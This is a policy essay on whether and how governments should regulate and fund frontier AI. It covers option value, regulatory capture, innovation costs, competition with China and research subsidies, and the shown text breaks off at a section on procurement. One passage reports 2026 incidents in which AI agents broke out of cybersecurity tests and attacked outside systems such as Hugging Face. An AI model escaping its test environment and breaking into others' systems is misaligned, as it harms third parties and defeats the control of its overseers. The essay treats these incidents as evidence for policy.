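Option value is what a government gains by postponing a decision until it knows more. Suppose a rule for AI agents would cost 20 and prevent a harm of 100, but there is only a 30% chance that the harm is real. If the government acts now, it pays 20 for certain and prevents 30 of harm on average:

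0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

If it waits a year and learns the truth, it pays for the rule only if the harm is real. By then it can prevent only a share of the harm, r, so waiting is worth

0.3 × (100r − 20)

Waiting has a higher expected net benefit than acting now, which yields 10, if r, the share of the harm that the government can still prevent later, is above about 0.53. Waiting saves 14 on average, because there is a 70% chance that the government will never need the rule, which costs 20, but it also allows an average of 30 × (1 − r) in harm that the government can no longer prevent. r may be close to 1 for AI-written spam and close to 0 for stolen model weights that help people make pathogens.

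The calculation assumes that the government will learn the truth within a year and then act. That is a strong assumption for a legislature like Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023 by Winter and Bullock's count. The table shows the results if there is only a 50% chance that the government both learns the truth and acts on it. Acting now is worth 10 in every row.

| Share of harm still preventable (r) | Value of waiting if the government is sure to learn and act | Value of waiting if there is an even chance |
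|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 12 |

With an even chance, waiting is better only if r exceeds about 0.87. The example also assumes that the rule works perfectly and costs the same next year. If companies build products around the lack of a rule, raising its cost to 30, r must exceed 0.63 even for a government that is sure to learn and act.

The result depends on the 30% chance of harm as much as on any other assumption. If the chance were 10%, acting now would lose 10 on average, and waiting would be better whatever the value of r. Nobody can measure this chance for a new technology, and people who disagree about regulating AI often disagree about how high it is.

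Option value can also be a reason to act. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about wild land. People can build a dam later if they leave a valley alone, but they can't easily restore a valley they have flooded, so uncertainty is a reason to delay the dam. With AI, a company often takes the irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. A government that wants to keep its options open might have to stop the company from publishing them until the government knows more.

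### Rules that outlast their reasons

So far the example has assumed that the government can't recover any of the rule's cost after adopting it. Suppose instead the rule costs only 5 in its first year, and the government repeals it if the harm turns out to be imaginary. Acting now is then worth 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 5 = 20.5, and waiting is better only if r exceeds 0.88. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on rules being hard to remove.

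Technology often overtakes laws, and Winter and Bullock give two examples. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital audio recorders include a system that blocked copies of copies. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the law didn't cover. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after Governor Newsom vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another statute to lower the threshold.

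Both laws went out of date by restricting too little, whereas critics of regulation usually fear rules that restrict too much. They support writing flexible rules more than they support writing none. The American rules that narrowed nuclear power to a few reactor designs are a better example of early rules doing lasting damage.

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed to a House working group a temporary ban on new AI rules to guard against such mistakes. He said the ban would give small developers breathing space and give officials time to find out which problems need rules. Existing law would still apply. One of his precedents is a 2004 law that bars federal regulators from setting most safety rules for passengers on commercial spacecraft. That ban originally ran until 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended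 it, most recently to 2028, which suggests that a temporary ban on rules can be hard to end.

The spaceflight law has one feature worth copying. Regulators may restrict a design or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to it, so they can act on what they have learned without waiting for Congress.

### Would AI companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture is another reason for restraint. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, controlled which airlines could fly between American states from 1938, and it let no new company become a major carrier in the four decades before Congress deregulated the industry.

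The Cato Institute expects something similar in AI, because large companies can absorb compliance costs that start-ups can't. It argues that rules based on model size or computing power favour large companies. That seems backwards for the American laws on frontier models, which exempt smaller developers. The argument would fit a licence required of every developer much better. Thierer and his co-authors make a stronger complaint in R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. They object that Texas legislators proposed an AI council with power to ensure "ethical" development, a term so vague that lobbyists could heavily influence how it is applied.

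AI companies have given critics good reason to be suspicious. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later the company was lobbying against SB 1047, according to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In 2026 AI companies again asked for regulation. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory pre-release tests modelled on drug approval and for government power to block unsafe models. Winter and Bullock say that OpenAI proposed a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and that some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits.

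An executive might make these requests to keep out competitors, or because they fear the technology but can't slow down alone. Outsiders can't observe the motive, but they can read the proposed terms. According to the AI Now Institute, SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense against lawsuits. Such a provision deserves much more suspicion than a duty to report accidents. Amodei's proposal is harder to judge because the government could use it to block Anthropic's own models, but few new competitors could afford years of testing.

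The risk of regulatory capture is not always a reason to wait, because companies that can influence a regulator can also persuade politicians to do nothing. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, after much of the industry had lobbied against it. Concern about corporate influence is therefore a reason to examine decisions not to regulate as carefully as the rules that governments adopt.

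### How much innovation does regulation cost?

Some of the best evidence comes from French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must, among other things, create a health and safety committee and set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below this threshold were much less likely to innovate.

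Such companies might differ from others for many reasons, so the economists also studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules discouraged incremental inventions but not radical ones, since a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a big success.

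AI laws have thresholds too. A developer with $490 million in revenue has some reason to stay below the $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act. But publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with that revenue, and few companies are near the threshold.

Research on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, also finds economic harm. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* summarizes studies in which companies lost revenue and venture funding. Some moved from radical new products to incremental improvements, the opposite of the French pattern. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. This may not all have been a loss, since some of those apps may have depended on collecting data that their users would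 rather have kept private.

Brookings mainly blames uncertainty about what the law requires. If that is right, having no AI law is not necessarily better for innovation, because a company that doesn't know whether courts will treat its chatbot as a product also faces uncertainty.

The most direct evidence on AI is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Markeviciute (2026), writing for Euronews, reports that the study attributes this mainly to data protection rules. The British figure fits this explanation, because Britain has no AI statute but kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU without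 delay, so this drawback of regulation looks moderate.

GovAI's data on when American products arrived don't show that European companies invent less. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, sees no convincing evidence that the EU's protection of rights explains its weak AI market. Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research was already only 22% in 2003, compared with 55% for the United States, and Europe's share fell to 18% by 2013, before the GDPR took effect. The R Street Institute cites economists' forecast that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to a company's AI spending, but the forecast predates ChatGPT.

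Regulation can clearly reduce innovation, but some rules reduce it far more than others. The GDPR affects almost every business that handles personal data, whereas American frontier laws mostly require a few very rich companies to publish plans and report accidents. Those laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect properly.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Even a small regulatory burden might matter if the United States is in a race with China. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that Thierer was addressing, has said that the country must "win the battle against China" and should not regulate like Europe. The argument is that American rules would slow American companies, letting Chinese companies catch up and giving China a lasting military and economic advantage.

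Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes each of its assumptions. Abiri argues that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Good rules also do not necessarily slow an industry, since environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. A country that builds dangerous AI faster may also make itself less safe, because terrorists and foreign spies can use the same capabilities.

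The spread of capabilities can be an argument for or against waiting. If the American lead is only a few months, a six-month licensing process could use it up, although a duty to report accidents would not. The claim that rules don't slow innovation is too optimistic, given the French and GDPR studies. The security argument is the most convincing. A lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights, so rules that make laboratories protect them would help the United States compete.

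Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute another assumption, that China doesn't regulate AI. China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021, on synthetic media since 2022 and on generative AI since 2023. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the filing China requires before public release. The Chinese government has also discouraged the country's laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, although it is better than the Chinese chips they can get. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a country racing to build the best models whatever the consequences would not do that.

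This is good evidence that China restricts its companies, but weaker evidence that American safety rules would be harmless. China's rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory might face fewer delays in training a dangerous model than an American one would under strict licensing. China's refusal of American chips may also be a way to compete, since it creates demand for Chinese ones.

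Some politicians and activists now use competition with China to argue for restrictions. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accuses foreign policy hawks and safety activists of wanting to stop companies from running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. If fear of China can justify both restricting companies and leaving them alone, the decision must also depend on the particular rule and how much time it would take.

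### Preparing before regulating

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy between waiting and acting, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend very large sums on their ability to regulate later. Winter and Bullock think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody knows enough to write detailed rules for it. They also expect that governments will eventually have to oversee AI and will need years to build the expertise.

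Much of it consists of gathering information. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never finished would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. They would also add independent audits and protect more whistleblowers, because California's SB 53 covers only employees who work on catastrophic risks. Governments would also need to hire more experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times as much funding as CAISI, and they consider even that far too little.

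They want rules that can adapt. An agency, rather than a statute, would define "frontier model", and some duties would take effect only after a specified event. They also oppose preempting state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Richards similarly testified to the House Judiciary Committee that measured action now leaves Congress free to pass a broad law later, when it knows more about the dangers and how the state laws have worked.

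The earlier example shows why preparation can be worth paying for. If r is 0.5, waiting is worth 9 and acting now is worth 10. Suppose the government spends 1 on staff and monitoring, so that it spots the harm sooner and r rises to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 14, more than either acting now or waiting unprepared.

Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that governments need hardly worry about the money. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending, but that depends on how large the benefit is and what else the money could buy. They are more concerned that officials might use new powers too soon or to punish political enemies, so they don't recommend wider emergency powers.

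The strategy also involves more regulation than its description suggests, since mandatory reports and audits are binding rules. A moratorium like Thierer's could block them. Even a well-informed government can fail to act. Duties that take effect automatically would help, because legislators would vote on the response before the emergency.

An episode in June 2026 shows what can happen without preparation. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because someone might have found a way around their safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Officials later lifted the ban on one of them, Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign customers had already lost trust in American AI.

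### What did governments learn from the 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which gave governments some of the evidence they had been waiting for. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Before that summer, a legislator could reasonably have called such a danger speculative.

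The incidents partly support the case for waiting. They did far less damage than the catastrophes people fear from AI, so most of the harm from this kind of failure may still be preventable. They also showed that a useful rule would have to cover testing, since the agents were in testing and a law that applied only when a company released a model would have missed them.

But governments learned less, and more slowly, than the example assumes, partly because even OpenAI found out about the attack from the victim. SB 53 already required companies to report critical incidents, but it counts a loss of control as critical only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in that only compromises another company's computers may not qualify. California could pass a short amendment to cover such break-ins.

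Governments have been slow to act on what they learned. California waited until November to sue OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, has not passed Congress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and a colleague attacked the bill in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), partly because they expect it to damage competition and free speech. After the midterm elections, Londono argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto could push the new Congress towards a lighter law.

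Five months is not long for a legislature, and the incidents don't justify every proposal. They provide little evidence about whether superintelligence is near or whether a pause would work, so there is still a case for waiting before adopting a pause. Waiting for more evidence before requiring companies to report break-ins is much harder to defend. Governments now know that break-ins happen, and a reporting requirement would be a small burden and would help them learn about the ones they haven't heard of.

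## How much frontier AI research do governments pay for, and does the money steer it?

A government that writes no rules for AI can still influence it by paying for research. Governments once paid for much of the research in the field, but companies now pay for nearly all work on frontier models. Public money can matter for research that companies have little reason to do. Governments also help AI companies through the tax code, tariffs, loans and land.

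### When a few public funders could decide a field's future

In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) began paying for Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It also supported AI at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and for years its managers let the laboratories choose their own problems. This changed after Congress told the Pentagon in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military use. ARPA ended its speech recognition programme in 1976, although a Carnegie Mellon system had met the goal of recognizing about 1,000 words. ARPA's money had sustained AI research when the field had few customers, but the laboratories depended on one agency's priorities.

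Britain's Science Research Council cut its support for AI research on the advice of one outsider, the mathematician James Lighthill, who reported in 1973 that the field had fallen far short of its promises. Substantial work continued at only a few universities. The cuts helped drive AI research abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who earned a doctorate in Edinburgh, had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for the United States. The government returned to the field in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, after Japan had announced a large computing programme.

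Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked American military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by governments and private donors, helped pay for his research. In 2004 it started a small programme on neural networks under Hinton, when most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and every frontier model is now based on neural networks.

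CIFAR's programme shows that a small amount of long-term funding can save an unpopular idea. But it is an easy case to pick in hindsight, because people tend to forget the unpopular ideas that public grants supported and that never worked. Canada also kept only part of the gain, since Google bought the winning team's company within months of its win.

### What governments spend now

The US government spent an estimated $4.2 billion on AI research in the fiscal year ending September 2025. This is the sum of two totals in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a report by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. About $2.4 billion was for "core AI", which NITRD defines as projects mainly about AI, and $1.8 billion was for the AI part of other projects. The total omits classified programmes, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal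 AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes, so it understates military and intelligence spending.

Much of this money has little to do with frontier models. The National Institutes of Health spend the most, about $1.3 billion, largely on medical research that uses AI. No agency publishes a figure for frontier models alone. The full $4.2 billion is about 2% of all federal research and development spending, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $192.2 billion for the same year.

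The Trump administration's main research programme for AI is the Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025. It is meant to speed up science by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI models. In 2026 the department announced awards to 278 projects, involving 157 companies and 142 universities. The largest award, for a nuclear energy project, is $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total according to the American Institute of Physics.

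The rest of the programme's budget is less clear. The White House requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027 (Buntz, 2026). But the request left out the American Science Cloud, which the Energy Department has called the "cornerstone" of the mission's computing platform (APS News, 2026). House appropriators support the mission but have asked for more detail on its costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

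The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives university researchers computing time, data and models. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the Biden administration requested $30 million for the pilot in fiscal 2025. Companies supply much of what it offers. The AI Now Institute says they donate resources through a marketplace run by the National Science Foundation (NSF).

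The table compares these programmes with those of other governments and with company spending.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research | $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025 (estimate) | Unclassified research, including medical and other projects that use AI |
| Genesis Mission awards, 2026 | About $300 million | 278 projects, some lasting several years |
| US National AI Research Resource | $30 million requested for fiscal 2025 | The pilot, without donated computing time |
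| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion target, announced in 2025 | Public and private money for up to five computing centres |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), set up in 2025 | Investments in companies over several years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million, opened in 2025 | One public supercomputer |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year as of 2025 | Staff, model tests and research grants |
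| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Servers, buildings and other equipment, some of it not for AI |

The European figure is a target for total investment. The EU itself plans to pay for at most 17% of the computing equipment, with member states paying at least as much. China's AI fund is only part of its state support. A separate state fund for chips, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. SCSP (2024), a Washington think tank, described China as subsidizing computing power and giving private companies data to train models. Local governments add their own money, so no single total for China is reliable.

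### Is the gap really 170 to 1?

Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that the largest technology companies will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about 170 times the federal AI research budget, but the comparison is misleading because the first figure is for equipment and the second is for research.

A research budget pays mostly for a year's work, whereas companies use a server or a building for many years. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Google as saying that about 65% of its recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the same split holds for the whole $725 billion and data centres last 20 years on average, the cost per year of use is

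(0.65 × 725) ÷ 6 + (0.35 × 725) ÷ 20 ≈ $91 billion

Most of this equipment probably serves customers rather than researchers. If a third of it is used for research, the annual cost falls to about $30 billion, which is seven times the federal figure instead of 170 times. The third is an assumption, because companies don't publish the split. Some of the $725 billion isn't for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

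Other corrections widen the gap again, because companies also pay researchers' salaries and use equipment from earlier years, while the federal total includes a lot of medicine and other science. For frontier models alone, governments almost certainly fund only a tiny share of the research. ARPA could once decide whether a speech laboratory survived, but a government with this small a share cannot decide which large model gets trained.

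### How governments help outside the research budget

Research grants can favour one subject over another because officials or expert reviewers choose which projects to fund. Free computing time can too, because whoever runs the machine decides which projects get it. Other forms of support mostly reward companies for spending more, whatever they build.

One of these is immediate depreciation. A company that buys equipment can normally deduct the price from its taxable profit only gradually, as the equipment wears out. A 2025 US law lets it deduct the whole price in the first year. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and pays 21% tax on its profit. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $42 million each year, while deducting it immediately would save $210 million at once. The total is the same, but at 8% interest, getting the savings early is worth about $29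 million.

That is 3% of the price. If servers make up 65% of the $725 billion and all are in the United States, the total benefit would be worth about $14 billion, more than three times what the government spends on AI research. Economists who defend the rule point out that companies can already deduct wages immediately, so the rule treats machines and workers alike. The rule helps profitable companies most, because a start-up with no profit has no tax to reduce.

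Tariff exemptions also help AI companies. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, cites Joseph Politano's estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government $19 billion in 2025. Whether this is a subsidy depends on the baseline. Trump imposed new tariffs on most imports that year, so the exemption left AI companies better off than furniture importers, but hardly better off than they had been in 2024. Either way, officials chose to exempt computer equipment from a tax on other imports.

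The government can also lend money or promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. In a July 2025 executive order, the president told the Commerce Department to support data centres with loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. When Chen wrote, the White House had announced no further details about the form of this support.

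Federal land is useful mainly because it can come with power lines and faster permits. The Energy Department has chosen four sites for private data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Biden had also ordered agencies to lease land for AI, but wanted companies to match their electricity use with new clean power. Trump dropped that condition and has also ordered agencies to find land for coal and nuclear plants. A lease can therefore steer how a company powers its data centre, though neither president used leases to decide what kind of AI companies should build.

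### Who takes the risk and who keeps the gain?

Chen argues that this support makes the public share the risks of private AI spending without giving it a share of the rewards. How far that is true depends on the type of support.

| Support | What the public can lose | Who keeps most of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The whole grant, if the work fails | Anyone who uses published results, and the owner of any patent |
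| Public computing time | The cost of the machine | The researchers and companies that use it |
| Immediate depreciation | Tax revenue, mostly through delay | The company |
| Tariff exemption | Tariff revenue | The importer, and its customers if prices fall |
| Loan or guarantee | The unpaid part of the loan | The company, after interest and fees |
| Federal land | Other uses of the land during the lease | The company, after rent |

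Chen's argument fits loan guarantees best. Suppose the government guarantees a $1 billion loan for a data centre with a 10% chance of failing. If the data centre failed, the government could recover half the money by selling the equipment. The guarantee costs the public $50 million on average, while the owners keep everything they earn beyond the interest. AI chips lose value quickly, so the government might recover much less than half.

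The Energy Department once guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost nearly all the money. The department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early with interest and later became worth over a trillion dollars. The government received only interest from Tesla, although it could have asked for shares, and this is one argument for public equity stakes.

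But shareholders and private lenders still carry most of the risk of the AI boom. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If demand for AI collapses, Amazon's shareholders will lose far more than the Treasury will.

This could change if companies get the tax credit they have asked for. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to help extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. At the credit's current rate of 35%, the owner of a $10 billion data centre would receive $3.5 billion, nearly as much as the government spends on all AI research in a year. The credit would be hard to justify as a way to attract investment because, as Chen notes, AI data centres have no shortage of private capital. The public might pay for buildings that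 companies would have built anyway.

### Does public research money replace private money?

Public money achieves little if companies respond by cutting their own research. Economists call this crowding out. It could happen if a grant pays for work a company had already planned, or if public projects bid up the wages of scarce scientists. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much government research spending goes into higher pay for scientists, and that ignoring this could make the spending's effects look 30% to 50% larger than they are. This is a serious concern in AI because companies compete for a small number of researchers.

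The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when public research funding gives companies new ideas, trained staff, or laboratories they can use for other projects. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested which effect is stronger by comparing industries across OECD countries and studying individual companies in France.

Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics. For example, American defence research grew after the September 11 attacks, and this helped the aerospace industry more than industries that do little military work. The economists found that a 10% increase in publicly funded research led companies to spend about 5% to 6% more on their own research. Productivity also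 rose, and so did private research in the same industry abroad.

This is good evidence for crowding in, but applying the percentages to AI is risky. Suppose an industry receives $1 billion a year from the government for research and spends $10 billion of its own. A 10% rise in public money, or $100 million, would bring in another $500 million to $600 million from companies, which is plausible if the public money pays for important early work. If AI companies spend $100 billion on research, a 10% rise in the federal AI budget, or $420 million, would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion. An increase that large is hard to believe, because AI companies set their budgets mainly by what they expect to earn and what their rivals are doing. The study mostly concerns industries in which governments paid for a much larger share of the research.

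Research on small companies gives more direct evidence about grants. The NSF says that $1.6 billion in grants to start-ups over a decade led to more than $32 billion in later investment. But it chose promising companies, many of which would have found investors without its help. Sabrina Howell avoided this problem in a 2017 study of a similar Energy Department programme by comparing applicants that officials ranked just high enough to win a grant with those ranked just below. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect. Small grants apparently help most when they let a company test an idea that investors can't yet judge, and leading AI companies aren't in that position.

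Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy, using decades of congressional budgets to find changes in research funding that were not a response to economic conditions. Increases in non-defence research funding raised productivity, but only after many years, and the implied returns were 150% or more. They found no similarly clear benefit from defence research, which seems to conflict with the results of Moretti and his colleagues, though the two studies measure different things. The delay in productivity gains also suggests that a government judging an AI programme after two or three years will usually do so too soon.

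### The entrepreneurial state and its critics

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments not only fill gaps that markets leave but also take risks that private investors avoid, and sometimes create whole industries. The best-known example is the iPhone. American public money, much of it military, helped pay for the development of the internet and GPS, and for the research behind the voice assistant Siri. Mazzucato concludes that the public deserves part of the profits, for example through royalties, repayable loans or company shares.

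Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an ingredient is different from inventing the product. The Pentagon built GPS to guide its forces, and no official was planning a smartphone. They also object that a list of successes leaves out the failures and what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money. One failure was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed Britain in the early 1980s. It spent over 50 billion yen in ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning, and few customers wanted them.

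The critics are right that the iPhone doesn't prove officials can choose products, but that doesn't show the public research was unnecessary. Apple didn't have to consider who would pay for satellites because the Pentagon had already paid for them. Deep learning supports a modest version of Mazzucato's argument in the same way. Public and charitable money kept neural network research going, and companies then supplied the chips, data and engineers that made the networks useful. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without a government programme for it.

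Mazzucato's claim about profits is weaker than her claim about research. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices and better products. Companies also pay tax on their profits, though Mazzucato answers that many have become good at avoiding it. If AI follows the historical pattern, the public will get most of the benefit without owning anything. It might not if a few companies control the best models and can keep prices high.

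Public research can expand what companies are able to build, but companies still choose what to build. A government that wants a particular result has to pay for work close to that result or attach conditions to its money.

### What a small share can still steer

A small budget has the most influence on research that companies spend little on. For example, the leading machine-learning conferences published only nine papers from 2019 to 2026 on how to control a misbehaving model. Twenty grants of $500,000 would cost $10 million, about a quarter of 1% of the federal AI research budget, and could plausibly produce more than nine papers in a couple of years. The same $10 million would make no difference to the development of a frontier model.

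Governments have begun to fund AI safety research on a small scale. In 2023 the NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. Some of this overlaps with research the leading companies already do, so a careful funder would look for subjects they neglect. Grants can also produce results that nobody uses, because a company may ignore a published safety method that makes its model slower or more expensive to run.

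Testing models is also cheap and can have a large effect. In 2025 CAISI, the federal testing body, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The testing changed a product used by millions of people, at a negligible cost compared with building it. But CAISI depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI decided what to do with the results.

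University researchers need computing power, but not always much. A Stanford team showed this in 2022 with FlashAttention, a method that makes language models faster by moving less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. Federal agencies paid for part of the work, and AI companies soon adopted it widely. The small grant brought an impressive return, but FlashAttention made the existing kind of AI cheaper and did not change the field's direction.

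Some research, such as studying how dangerous abilities appear during training, requires large machines. Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 advanced chips, is big enough for academics to train mid-sized models and study their internals, but not to reproduce a frontier model. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 such chips. India's public AI cloud is smaller than those of large companies, although the AI Now Institute notes that start-ups value its discounted prices.

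The institute doubts that public computing makes academics independent, because governments buy the chips from the same few companies or rely on their donations. It says commercial firms still "define the horizon for research" in such programmes. That worry is strongest when a company donates the computing time and can withdraw it. A researcher on a publicly owned machine still uses Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has no say in whether the project studies medical scans or a model's tendency to deceive.

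### Budget cuts are decisions too

A budget cut is better evidence of a policy choice than a missing regulation is, because officials propose a number and legislators accept or change it. If Congress passes no AI law, companies carry on as before, but agencies run out of money unless it passes a budget or at least a temporary law that continues existing funding.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research, a third less than the estimate for the previous year. NITRD attributes the fall partly to efficiency savings and partly to agencies usually spending more than they request in priority areas. The administration requested about $3.9 billion for the NSF's total budget, while the House bill offered $7.0 billion and the Senate bill $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress settled on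 $8.75 billion. It also gave the other main research agencies more than the president had requested, according to the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

The administration tried again for 2027, requesting $3.96 billion for the NSF, 55% less than in 2025. Of that, $655 million would go to AI. AI would be cut much less than most other subjects, but the directorate for computer science would lose 63% of its budget, and the one for social science would close. The plan protects research that is already succeeding, and a funder with the same priorities in 2004 would probably have passed over neural networks.

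*Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut to the NSF, Senate appropriators backed a modest increase, and Congress has until December 11 to decide. The White House and the House also want to cut the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. According to AIP, the House would give NIST around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, and the White House would give it $854 million. Neither figure shows what CAISI would get, but a smaller NIST will find it harder to expand the testing of frontier models.

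Cuts can also change the direction of research. Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) studied researchers at 22 American universities after federal funding for their narrow fields suddenly fell. They published less and were less likely to found high-tech companies, but they took out more patents, and private companies owned a larger share of those patents. Private funding replaced part of the lost money. If AI follows the same pattern, cutting federal grants will move some university research towards what companies want and make the results harder for others to use.

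Control over the remaining money also matters. Kovac reports in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that the White House budget office planned rules that would have given political appointees control of science grants. Such control would let a government steer research much more firmly, towards AI safety or away from it, and punish universities it dislikes. Congress paused the change in a temporary spending law. According to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), the pause depends on that law, so Congress will have to renew it or risk letting the appointees take over.

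## Does government buying change what AI companies make?

The US government funds very little frontier AI research, but it is a customer of most of the companies that do it. It buys their models for offices, laboratories and military commands. As a customer, it can ask for changes to products that a research funder never sees. Procurement, meaning government buying and the conditions attached to it, can therefore influence AI even where no law does.

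### How a customer shapes a product

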